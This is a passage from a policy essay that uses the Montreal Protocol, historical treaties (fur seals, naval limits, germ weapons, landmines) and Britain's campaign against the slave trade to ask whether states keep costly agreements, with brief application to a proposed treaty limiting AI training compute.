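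The substitutes still needed a lot of work, and research on them increased greatly, but it was affordable. DuPont's programme, the largest in the industry, came to $45 million in 1989, a small fraction of the $21 billion that the EPA expected the treaty to cost the United States.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, estimated how CFC production rose with income in about 30 countries between 1976 and 1988. From that pattern, they projected that production would have tripled over the next fifty years without the protocol. Production stopped rising with income only at about $16,000 a person in 1986 dollars, so most of the growth would have come from developing countries, which therefore gave up the most.

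This suggests that the protocol required much more than governments would have done alone, but the projection assumes they would have kept behaving as they did before 1988. The evidence against CFCs became much stronger that year, and some governments would surely have responded to it, so tripling is better read as an upper estimate of what the treaty prevented.

### How a small cut can make a ban affordable

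Chayes and Chayes used the ozone agreements to show that governments can start with an easy commitment and tighten it later. Dugoua explains why tightening it may become cheaper.

Suppose halving CFC use would cost a country $10 billion, because companies can recycle CFCs, fix leaks and use pump sprays. Eliminating the other half with 1987 technology would cost $100 billion. Each of these cuts would spare the country $40 billion of harm, provided other countries did the same. The government would accept a 50 percent cut, which brings $40 billion of benefits for $10 billion, but refuse a full ban, which brings $80 billion of benefits for $110 billion.

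Chemical companies know that CFCs will become scarce, so they invest in substitutes that nobody would have bought before. Three years later, the cost of eliminating the second half has fallen from $100 billion to $30 billion. A full ban is now worthwhile, and the government agrees to it. It pays $40 billion in total for a ban it would have rejected at $110 billion.

In this example, the ban was cheap partly because of the first agreement. Someone who calculated the cost afterwards might miss this and conclude that the ban succeeded because it was cheap. This weakens the cost objection, because a treaty's final cost isn't fixed before governments sign it.

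But at each step, the government in the example accepted a cost smaller than the benefit it expected, and it never agreed to pay $110 billion. The same is true of the real governments, which refused a full ban in 1987 and agreed to one in 1990. The Montreal Protocol is therefore a good precedent for reaching a demanding goal in affordable steps, but a poor one for asking states to accept a large sacrifice all at once.

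The process also needs a first step that companies believe will last, and research that succeeds. It works best when people can get what they want without the harmful product. People could have refrigeration and antiperspirant without CFCs, but it is much less obvious what could replace frontier AI.

Falkner adds that chemical companies' choices in turn shaped what governments would accept. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes, so they relied on the companies to tell them what was feasible. DuPont and France's Atochem expanded production of HCFCs, while ICI moved more quickly to HFCs. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted an early end to some HCFCs, but the United States and France were more reluctant.

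DuPont's plans did not entirely work out. It lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business when electronics companies switched to cleaning with water or changed their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. Congress also taxed the extra profits that producers made as CFCs became scarce. By 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues, only about 15 percent of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to HFCs and similar compounds, the expensive substitutes debated in 1987. The rest did not need them, because users had found a different technology, stopped leaks or done without.

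### Trade bans and payments

The protocol restricts trade in CFCs with countries that haven't joined. It also threatened to ban imports of those countries' goods if they contained CFCs or were made using them. A country that stayed out would therefore have lost its suppliers and many of its customers. Without such rules, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, which would have sold to everyone else.

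A trade ban costs the countries that impose it little, unlike the punishments in Barrett's model. A country that has stopped making CFC refrigerators can easily refuse to import them, and its own manufacturers may welcome the ban. The threat was also serious from the start, because nearly all the main producing countries signed in 1987. Much of the CFC use in developing countries was in factories that belonged to multinationals based in member states or that made goods for export to those states.

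The economist Ulrich Wagner argues that the trade measures brought about the protocol's near-universal membership. This is plausible but hard to test. Members seldom had to impose the threatened trade restrictions because almost every country joined, and the same would have been true if countries had joined for other reasons.

Developing countries had less to gain from the treaty, partly because skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, and they had more to lose. India and China also pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced more than 90 percent of the CFCs. But CFC use was growing quickly in developing countries, and the treaty would have failed without them. So in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra cost of switching developing countries to substitutes. Richer countries also promised to help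 them get the technology, but refused to make companies license it, which protected DuPont and its competitors.

The fund is a side payment, and a large exception to the idea that the treaty was cheap for everyone. Complying cost poorer countries enough that somebody else had to pay. Their remaining cost may be low once they receive the money, but that is a result of the agreement.

### Exemptions and cheating

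The protocol doesn't restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that companies use as *feedstocks*, the raw materials for making other chemicals. The drafters assumed only about 0.5 percent of these feedstocks would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that continuing industrial emissions are now slowing the recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), feedstocks and space debris could delay it by up to a decade. As with fishing in Antarctica and spy satellites in orbit, governments left out an activity that was worth a lot to them, though in this case they had reason to think it was harmless.

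The most serious known breach involved CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, so the amount in the air should have been falling steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, and concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

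The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

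Two decades after rich countries stopped making CFCs, some small companies still broke the law to avoid the price of substitutes. The offenders seem to have been private businesses acting against their government's policy, so the case is weak evidence about whether a state would cheat, but better evidence about how hard cheating is to detect. Scientists took about six years to notice the breach and another year to locate it, which they could do partly because two monitoring stations happened to be downwind. The treaty easily survived the delay because a few foam makers could gain only a little from cheating and the damage to the ozone layer was small and slow.

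### Where the regime stands in 2026

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Montreal Protocol. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), puts the expected return to 1980 ozone levels at 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Those dates come from a 2022 assessment by WMO and the UN Environment Programme, and a new one is due at the end of 2026.

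The size of the ozone hole varies a lot from year to year. It was small in 2025, but in September 2026 it reached 10.5 million square miles (27 million square kilometres), the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The US weather and ocean agency NOAA (2026) attributes the large hole to the weather and says the long-term recovery is still on track.

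HFCs, which companies developed as the long-term replacement for CFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year. That October the protocol's parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 percent over the following decades, although these chemicals do almost no harm to ozone. The Ozone Secretariat's briefing *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment and that world HFC production and use peaked in 2023. Substitutes for many uses of HFCs already existed in 2016, so governments could expect to afford the first cuts under this agreement too.

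Paying for the next steps is proving harder. The parties met in Kigali again in November 2026 and agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's expert panel had estimated developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The Ozone Secretariat calls the $695 million adequate. If it isn't, developing countries will have to cover more of the cost themselves, and their compliance will better test whether they would keep the agreement without being paid to.

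Monitoring has also become a weak point. Measurements show more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, in the air than countries' reports account for. The parties asked for more analysis but couldn't agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade. The existing network is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Illegal production in a region with no stations downwind could go on much longer than it did in eastern China.

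## Have states kept agreements that cost them a great deal?

The Montreal Protocol tightened its requirements in steps that governments could afford, and countries that couldn't afford them received funding. Under some other agreements, at least one government gave up a profitable business or a weapon that its armed forces wanted. Four of these agreements are well documented. They are famous cases rather than a random sample, but they show what happened as the sacrifice grew or shrank.

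| Agreement | What the parties gave up | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Fur seal convention, 1911 | Hunting seals at sea | Lasted until 1941, with a successor from 1957 to 1984 |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Many existing battleships and most new ones | Ended in 1936, after Japan gave notice |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germ and toxin weapons | Still in force, though the Soviet Union broke it in secret |
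| Landmine ban, 1997 | Anti-personnel mines | Still in force, though five states left in 2025 and 2026 |

### Sharing the fur seals

Northern fur seals spend most of the year at sea and come ashore in summer to breed on a few islands in the North Pacific. The largest herd bred on the Pribilof Islands, which the United States acquired with Alaska in 1867. Russia had a herd on the Commander Islands, and Japan had a very small one on Robben Island.

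Hunters on land can choose to kill only young males, and because a bull mates with dozens of females, they can take most of those males without shrinking the herd. At sea they can't tell the sexes apart. According to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *The Fur Seals Convention* (1912), females made up 50 to 85 percent of the skins taken at sea. Many were pregnant and had also left a pup on shore that would starve, so a single shot could kill three seals. Other seals sank before the hunters could reach them.

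Hunting seals from ships became a business in about 1881. In 1894 crews took nearly 62,000 skins from the American herd, but by 1911 there were so few seals left that they took only about 12,700. The catch on the Pribilof Islands fell from 100,000 in most years before 1890 to 12,006.

The seals would have been worth more in total if everyone had stopped hunting them at sea, but most of the gain would have gone to the countries with breeding islands. Canada, which Britain represented in foreign affairs, had none. The United States tried seizing Canadian schooners, but a tribunal in Paris ruled in 1893 that it had no authority over them. The tribunal closed the waters within 60 miles of the Pribilofs, but the seals usually travelled three times that far to feed. In 1897 Congress banned Americans from hunting seals at sea, but hunters from other countries continued. Japanese crews, who weren't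 bound by the Paris rules, began hunting the American herd in 1901, and by 1911 they had almost entirely replaced the Canadians.

Britain rejected or put off American proposals for more than a decade, according to *The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, a 1911 editorial in the American Journal of International Law. Britain wanted cash for the Canadian sealers. The United States refused to pay anyone for abandoning a business that it considered unprofitable and bound to destroy itself. It offered Britain a share of the skins taken on land, but insisted on the right to stop killing seals altogether, in which case Britain would have received no skins. The solution was for the United States to pay Britain and Japan $200,000 each as an advance on future skins.

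Under the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, the United States and Russia each gave 15 percent of their skins to Canada and 15 percent to Japan. Japan gave 10 percent of its small harvest to each of the other three. Any party's navy could seize a ship hunting seals, though only the ship's own country could try the crew. The parties also closed their ports to sealers and banned imports of skins that lacked an official certificate. A poacher who escaped the patrols therefore couldn't sell the skins in London, where the United States auctioned its own.

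A rough calculation suggests that this was a reasonable bargain for Japan. At the $35 a skin that American officials assumed, its 1911 catch was worth about $445,000. But the catch at sea had halved in six years. If it had kept falling at that rate, Japanese crews would have taken about 85,000 more skins by 1926, worth about $3 million before the cost of ships, crews and supplies. American officials forecast that the Pribilofs could yield 262,000 skins over the same fifteen years, and Japan's 15 percent share would be worth about $1.4 million. On those figures, Japan came out ahead unless its sealers' profits were more than 46 percent of their sales.

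The payments turned out smaller than that. *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State (Johnson)* records that Britain and Japan each received credits of $273,038 for the five years to 1927, or about $55,000 a year. At that rate, Japan's break-even margin falls to about 27 cents in the dollar, not counting its share of the Russian skins. The United States had saved the herd but lost $780,872 on its seal service in the same five years.

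The treaty's success also made it more tempting to break. In 1912 the House committee had warned that hunting at sea would probably be "immensely profitable" after fifteen years of protection, and that the other parties might return to it unless their shares were worth more. From December 1925 any party could end the treaty for everyone by giving a year's notice. The following year, *The Japanese Ambassador (Matsudaira) to the Secretary of State* reported that the seals had increased from about 140,000 to about 840,000 and were damaging Japanese fisheries. American experts were sure that the Pribilof seals did not go near those fisheries. Japan wanted to allow some hunting at sea again, but the United States wouldn't attend a conference with the Soviet government, which it didn't recognise. Japan stayed in the treaty for another fourteen years, though it was free to leave.

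The treaty therefore lasted through a roughly sixfold increase in the number of seals there were to poach. This counts against the claim that agreements last only while states give up little by keeping them. The treaty may have lasted partly because Japan's payment was a percentage of the harvest and could grow with it, whereas a fixed sum agreed in 1911 would have shrunk relative to the harvest. Japan also had few places to sell poached skins. But the sums were small for a great power and had little to do with its security, so the case doesn't show whether a government would give up something it considered vital.

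Japan gave notice on 23 October 1940. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1940) reproduces the note in which Japan proposed a new agreement that would allow hunting at sea, end the sharing of skins and keep the total number of seals at 850,000. In June 1941 Grew, the American ambassador, suggested that Japan might be retaliating because the United States had ended a commercial treaty. He doubted that Japanese sealers would profit much without access to the American fur market.

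Herrington's *U.S. participation in conservation of international fishery resources* describes how the United States and Canada went on protecting the seals under their own agreement. In 1957 the original four countries concluded a new convention, which again gave Canada and Japan 15 percent shares. It lapsed in October 1984. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *North Pacific Fur Seal; Pribilof Island Population; Designation as Depleted* (1988) says that the other three countries ratified an extension, but the US Senate took no final action on it. One Pribilof islander blamed animal rights groups. The commercial harvest then stopped too, so this time the treaty's end didn't bring back the hunting it had banned.

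FAO's study of environmental agreements quotes a judgement that the fur seal treaty may have been the only conservation agreement before 1970 to make a significant difference to fisheries or wildlife. Having only four parties surely helped, because each could expect its own cheating to make the treaty collapse.

### The battleship bargain

In 1921 the battleship was still the main weapon at sea. Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history, and Japan's parliament had voted to build eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, which were faster than battleships but had thinner armour. That November, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that nobody build either type for ten years. He also wanted governments to scrap the ships they were building and to hold the American, British and Japanese fleets to a ratio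 of 10:10:6, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War.

The treaty of February 1922 kept most of this plan and gave France and Italy each about a third of the American allowance. The limits were lower than the existing fleets, according to the U.S. Navy's history of the conference, so the parties had to destroy ships as well as stop building them. Britain was to scrap 24 old ships, and Japan ten old and two new. Downs and colleagues report that specialists consider the treaty the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems.

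Even so, the governments gave up less than the size of the fleets suggests, because they already wanted to spend less. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, Britain formally ordered four huge ships a few weeks before the conference purely as bargaining chips. The Treasury never intended to pay for them. Most admirals thought the treaty endangered their countries, but politicians could use the money it saved to cut taxes or balance budgets.

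Japan's position was the hardest. Many of its naval officers wanted at least 70 percent of American strength, and the treaty offered 60. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in shrinking the American fleet as well. He also demanded that nobody strengthen fortifications on the Pacific islands. An American fleet crossing the ocean without forward bases would be weaker when it arrived, so this concession was worth a good deal to Japan. It was a side payment in security rather than money. (The United States has made similar bargains since, offering allies its protection partly so that they wouldn't build nuclear weapons.)

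For about five years the treaty seemed to work very well, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the naval agreements. Governments scrapped the ships they had promised to and cut their naval budgets. But the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in building those instead. A conference to limit cruisers failed in 1927. Another, in London in 1930, reached an agreement by allowing Japan almost 70 percent of American strength in smaller warships overall but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers.

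The signatories also cheated a lot. Downs and colleagues give the weight of the American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* as close to 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. The historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret, and that the United States failed to detect most of the violations.

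None of this ended the treaty. An overweight cruiser was useful but wouldn't decide a war. A rival's extra battleships might, but they took years to build and were very hard to hide. The parties could therefore be fairly sure of each other's main weapons while missing many smaller breaches.

The treaty ended because the Japanese government came to want a larger fleet more than it wanted the agreement. Another admiral, Katō Kanji, had sworn that "war with America starts today!" when Japan accepted the 60 percent ratio. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) describes how opposition grew inside the navy during the 1920s and led to a violent clash over the London agreement. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, got that agreement approved with the emperor's support. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he died after months of illness. His opponents gradually drove the treaty's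 supporters out of influential posts.

In the early 1920s political leaders thought that cutting military spending would make their countries richer, so they saw the savings as one of the treaty's main benefits. By the mid-1930s they had found that building warships could revive a depressed economy, so limiting construction now had an economic cost. Japan, which had invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations, now regarded having a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States as a humiliation, and it demanded equality. Both countries refused, confident that they could win an arms race.

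Japan gave notice at the end of 1934, and its delegates walked out of the last conference on 15 January 1936. The limits expired at the end of that year. In terms of the two-party model, the gain from breaking the treaty had gone up, and Japan's leaders thought they would lose less if it ended. They badly underestimated that loss. Hamaguchi had warned in 1930 that Japan couldn't win an arms race with the United States, but the people who agreed with him were no longer in charge.

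### Germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention required little sacrifice from the United States, but it required the Soviet Union to give up weapons it valued highly. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ and toxin weapons but provides for no routine inspections.

The United States had already decided to give up biological weapons. President Nixon ordered a review of the programme in 1969 and renounced it that November. Officials had concluded that germs were a poor weapon, because they act slowly and depend on the weather, and an epidemic might spread to friendly troops or civilians. Nuclear weapons already deterred the attacks that germ weapons were supposed to deter. Officials also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option, but Defence Secretary Melvin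 Laird favoured giving it up. The United States was already destroying its stocks when governments signed the treaty in April 1972.

Soviet leaders drew the opposite conclusion. Their scientists argued that genetic engineering could produce much better weapons, and many officials believed that the American programme was continuing in secret. In the early 1970s the government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made vaccines and drugs but also secretly developed weapons. Ken Alibek, its deputy head until he left for the United States in 1992, said the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its height in the late 1980s. Even if the true figure was half that, the programme was far larger than the one Nixon had closed. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in several months of wartime production.

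In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. They complained privately to Mikhail Gorbachev, whose help they wanted on arms control and the future of Germany. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, almost twenty years after Biopreparat began.

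The treaty gave the other parties few ways to respond. They could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States could have threatened to start making germ weapons again, but it had called them useless, so the threat would have been hard to believe. As in Barrett's model, a party that gave up so little by complying couldn't credibly threaten to stop.

This case supports the cost objection more directly than the other three, since the party that valued the weapons was the one that cheated. But if Soviet leaders really believed that the United States was cheating, inspections might have shown them that it wasn't and removed one of their reasons for continuing. It is hard to know how much this belief mattered, because the people who told them the United States was cheating often worked in the weapons programme and had an interest in continuing it.

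Governments have still not agreed on inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets. American officials have alleged in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### Landmines on Russia's border

The Ottawa Convention, which 122 countries signed in December 1997, bans anti-personnel mines. These mines explode when someone steps on or near them, and they go on killing and maiming civilians long after a war ends. Most of Europe gave up little under the ban, because few governments expected an invasion and they could still use anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by hand.

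Finland is an exception. It planned to defend its border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia partly with mines, so it stayed out of the treaty until 2012. When it joined, it had to destroy about a million of them. Poland, which ratified the treaty later that year, destroyed about a million too. Both governments therefore accepted a real military disadvantage, though it looked tolerable before Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Russia had never joined the treaty, and in 2023 its minefields did much to stop a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which made it harder to argue that mines were obsolete.

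On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom in choosing weapons. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. Its prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said the country faced no immediate military threat but that Russia was a long-term danger to Europe.

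A withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty takes effect six months after a government gives notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. About 160 states remained in the treaty.

Six European members of NATO share a border with Russia or Belarus, and only Norway stayed in the treaty. All six had accepted the same rules, and the members that left were among those whose security had worsened most. This is good evidence that states can be driven out of an agreement when it becomes more burdensome, though Norway's decision suggests that this doesn't always happen. The five that left also had little reason to fear retaliation. Russia wasn't bound by the treaty, so it couldn't respond by withdrawing, and the five shared the criticism because they left at about the same time.

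One of the treaty's rules probably made them leave sooner. If a state is at war when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until the war ends. This rule is meant to keep governments in the treaty when they are most tempted to use mines, but it means that a government that fears an invasion can't safely wait to see whether one happens. Ukraine was already at war, and in July 2025 it said it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty doesn't provide for suspension.

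### Leaving openly or cheating in secret

When restraint is more burdensome than a government will accept, it can leave the agreement or stay and cheat. Japan left the naval treaty openly because it wanted other countries to recognise it as an equal, which a secret fleet couldn't achieve. Finland and its neighbours also left the landmine treaty openly, since a minefield deters an invader only if the invader knows about it. The Soviet Union gained more by staying in the Biological Weapons Convention and cheating, because leaving would have warned its rivals and might have led them to rearm. Inspections therefore matter most where a state would benefit from breaking the rules while others keep them.

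The effect of one state's exit also depends on why the others joined. Japan's departure ended the naval limits for everyone, because Britain and the United States had accepted them to limit Japan. The landmine ban survived the departure of Finland and four other states because most members don't want mines, whether or not those states have them. This fits Barrett's theory that agreements with many members last where most of them would show restraint anyway.

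Governments usually have to give notice before they leave an agreement: two years for the naval treaty, one year for the fur seal convention, six months for the landmine ban and three months for the Biological Weapons Convention. A long notice period gives the other parties time to prepare or to change the departing state's mind. It can also keep a state bound while a country outside the agreement overtakes it.

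Finke considers this problem for a treaty that would limit the computing power used to train AI systems. Governments' views of AI's risks and benefits are likely to change faster than their views on most other subjects, so they will probably want to be able to withdraw. Finke's main worry is that a country outside the treaty could suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up with the members. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke proposes four months' notice of withdrawal, which is shorter than in most existing agreements.

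## Have societies given up valuable activities without a treaty to share the cost?

Japan stopped hunting seals at sea on condition that the other parties did the same and gave it a share of their sealskins. A country that holds back alone has no such assurance, and its rivals can take over the business it gives up. Yet Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, the largest known case of expensive restraint without such an agreement, lasted sixty years. If restraint lasted only when it was cheap, the campaign should have collapsed quickly.

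### What Britain gave up

In 1807 Parliament banned British subjects from trading in slaves and closed the British West Indies to slave imports. British ships had carried 52 percent of the people transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, put the value of that sugar at about 4 percent of British national income. (All these figures measure what slavery was worth to the British, not what it cost the people they enslaved.)

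Historians have also debated whether abolition cost Britain much. Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in 1944 that the plantations were already declining, so Britain was abandoning something it no longer needed. Seymour Drescher's trade statistics undercut this in 1977. According to The New York Review of Books, he showed that the West Indies' share of British trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline well after the ban. Eltis's *Economic Growth and the Ending of the Transatlantic Slave Trade* also disputes that Britain stood to gain from abolition.

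For decades after Britain banned the slave trade, other countries either kept it legal or didn't enforce their bans. In the thirty-five years after Britain's ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1850 Britain's share of the world's sugar had fallen to 15 percent. A treaty that every country enforced would have cost Britain less, because its rivals couldn't have expanded with new slaves from Africa.

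Kaufmann and Pape estimate the cost at 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Sugar shipping | 0.23% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
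| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05% |

These items add up to 1.95 percent, not 1.78. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, so the total may exclude it to avoid counting goods sold to slave traders twice.

Campaigners for a naval memorial have used the estimate to claim that the navy's West Africa Squadron alone took 2 percent of GDP. The historian Alan Lester points out that only the 0.05 percent relates to patrols. He is right about the squadron, but the lost trade still matters for the cost objection because it is part of the forgone value.

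A more serious problem is that several lines of the estimate seem to measure lost sales rather than lost income. A merchant who stopped supplying slave traders could put the same money and ships into another trade. If British businesses made up four-fifths of their losses this way, the total would fall from 1.78 to about 0.7 percent. *Imperial Measurement*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank, puts the contribution of slave-grown sugar to the British economy at just under 2.5 percent at its peak, so an average loss of 1.78 percent over sixty years also looks a little high.

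Even 0.7 percent of national income would be a large sacrifice. Rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of that income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996, and Norway, the most generous, gave about 0.8 percent.

### Sixty years of chasing slave ships

Britain found it much easier to ban its own slave trade than to stop other countries' ships. In 1817 a British court ruled that the navy had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime. Britain therefore needed a separate treaty with each country, and slave traders switched to the flags of countries that hadn't signed one.

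Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports new research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan on the patrols. At their peak around 1850, the patrols used more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet. Over the campaign, they captured some 1,600 ships carrying about 150,000 people, though Lester denies that the navy simply set these people free. Kaufmann and Pape count about 5,000 British deaths, mainly from disease.

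The patrols had a modest effect on the trade. Eltis estimates that British pressure of all kinds prevented the shipment of about 290,000 people, while some 2.25 million still reached the Americas between 1811 and 1860. He also estimates that British traders would have shipped at least 250,000 more people between 1811 and 1830 if Parliament had let them. Britain's own withdrawal may therefore have prevented the shipment of nearly as many people in twenty years as its pressure on other countries did in fifty.

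The largest drop came after Brazil passed a new law against the slave trade in 1850. British warships had just entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Kaufmann and Pape credit British coercion for the change. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) gives more weight to Brazil's own politics. Brazil had already outlawed the trade in 1831, to no effect, but by 1850 its state was stronger and its leaders had their own reasons to enforce a ban.

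### Why Parliament kept paying

Kaufmann and Pape trace the campaign to Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England. Many believed God would punish England for tolerating slavery. They also saw the planters as allies of the aristocracy and the established church, which denied Dissenters full civil rights. They wanted to end slavery as part of a plan to reform their own country, so they were less troubled that foreigners weren't sharing the cost.

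After 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of the electorate. In the elections from 1835 to 1857, the gap between the two main parties was only 4 to 16 percent of the vote, so neither party could safely offend them. Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting bargain a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, politicians trade votes on each other's causes. But the anti-slavery members agreed on little except slavery, so a party that took up their cause gained some popularity but few of their votes on other issues.

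Other scholars emphasize different causes, but their explanations don't depend on the campaign having been cheap either. Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on whether to end the patrols and found that ideology mattered most. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) connects the abolitionist movement to changes in the structure of the economy. This account is compatible with Kaufmann and Pape's, since the Dissenters came largely from the growing urban middle class.

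Parliament did retreat once, when consumers bore the cost through higher food prices. High duties on foreign sugar protected the British colonies, which now had to pay free workers, and cost consumers £5 million or more a year from 1835 to 1846. A government that tried to cut the duties fell in 1841, but in 1846 Parliament voted to equalise the duties on foreign and colonial sugar. Cheap slave-grown sugar came in, and by the late 1840s the number of enslaved people shipped from West Africa had risen to more than 78,000 a year, close to the record.

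Britain spent about £12 million suppressing the slave trade between 1816 and 1865, or roughly £240,000 a year. The sugar duties cost about twenty times as much. Parliament dropped the duties, then in 1850 rejected a motion to withdraw the African squadron, so it kept the cheaper policy, as the cost objection would predict. But it never reopened the British slave trade or restored slavery in its colonies, even though ending them had required the largest sacrifices.

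It was also safe for Britain to lose ground to the countries that continued the slave trade. Britain had the strongest navy in the world, and Cuba and Brazil, which gained most from its restraint, were no threat to it. The patrols did cause disputes with France and the United States, and Kaufmann and Pape think they helped end Britain's alliance with France. Still, no rival could have used the profits of the slave trade to overpower Britain. The case is good evidence that a state will bear a heavy economic cost alone for decades, but it doesn't show that a state would accept a serious military disadvantage.

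### Three technologies that societies held back

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has looked for more recent examples. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, has investigated three. The figures below are rough orders of magnitude from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

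| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Who held back | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Large countries and global organisations | Scientists and campaigners opposed the experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Some countries | Public opposition, bans and costly safety rules |
| Deliberate-infection vaccine trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic | Drug companies and ethics boards | Ethics boards had more to fear from approving a trial than from refusing it |

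Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at only $1–10 billion a year. No treaty specifically forbids it. Most climate scientists opposed research on it, which made funding hard to get, and environmental groups campaigned against particular experiments. This left governments without evidence that it was safe.

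This restraint is weakening. A 2006 paper by a Nobel laureate made solar geoengineering a more respectable subject, and the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years. Talati writes in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (2025) that by December 2025 the idea had moved from the margins into open dispute and investment was growing. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) also describes growing talk of it as an emergency remedy. The British research agency ARIA has funded work on how to govern it, including some of the research time for Möller and Young's essay *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*. According to Worldcrunch's *Block The Sun! Make Some Mist!*, field research is still limited to "a handful of small-scale outdoor experiments".

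Nuclear power shows how much restraint can vary between countries. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, while neighbouring France built many reactors. The United States never banned it, but AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that safety rules made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Opponents could point to accidents such as Chernobyl and Fukushima, which people remembered for decades. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. Some governments have since turned back towards nuclear power. In 2025, Belgium repealed its phase-out law and Italy's cabinet backed a bill to allow new reactors.

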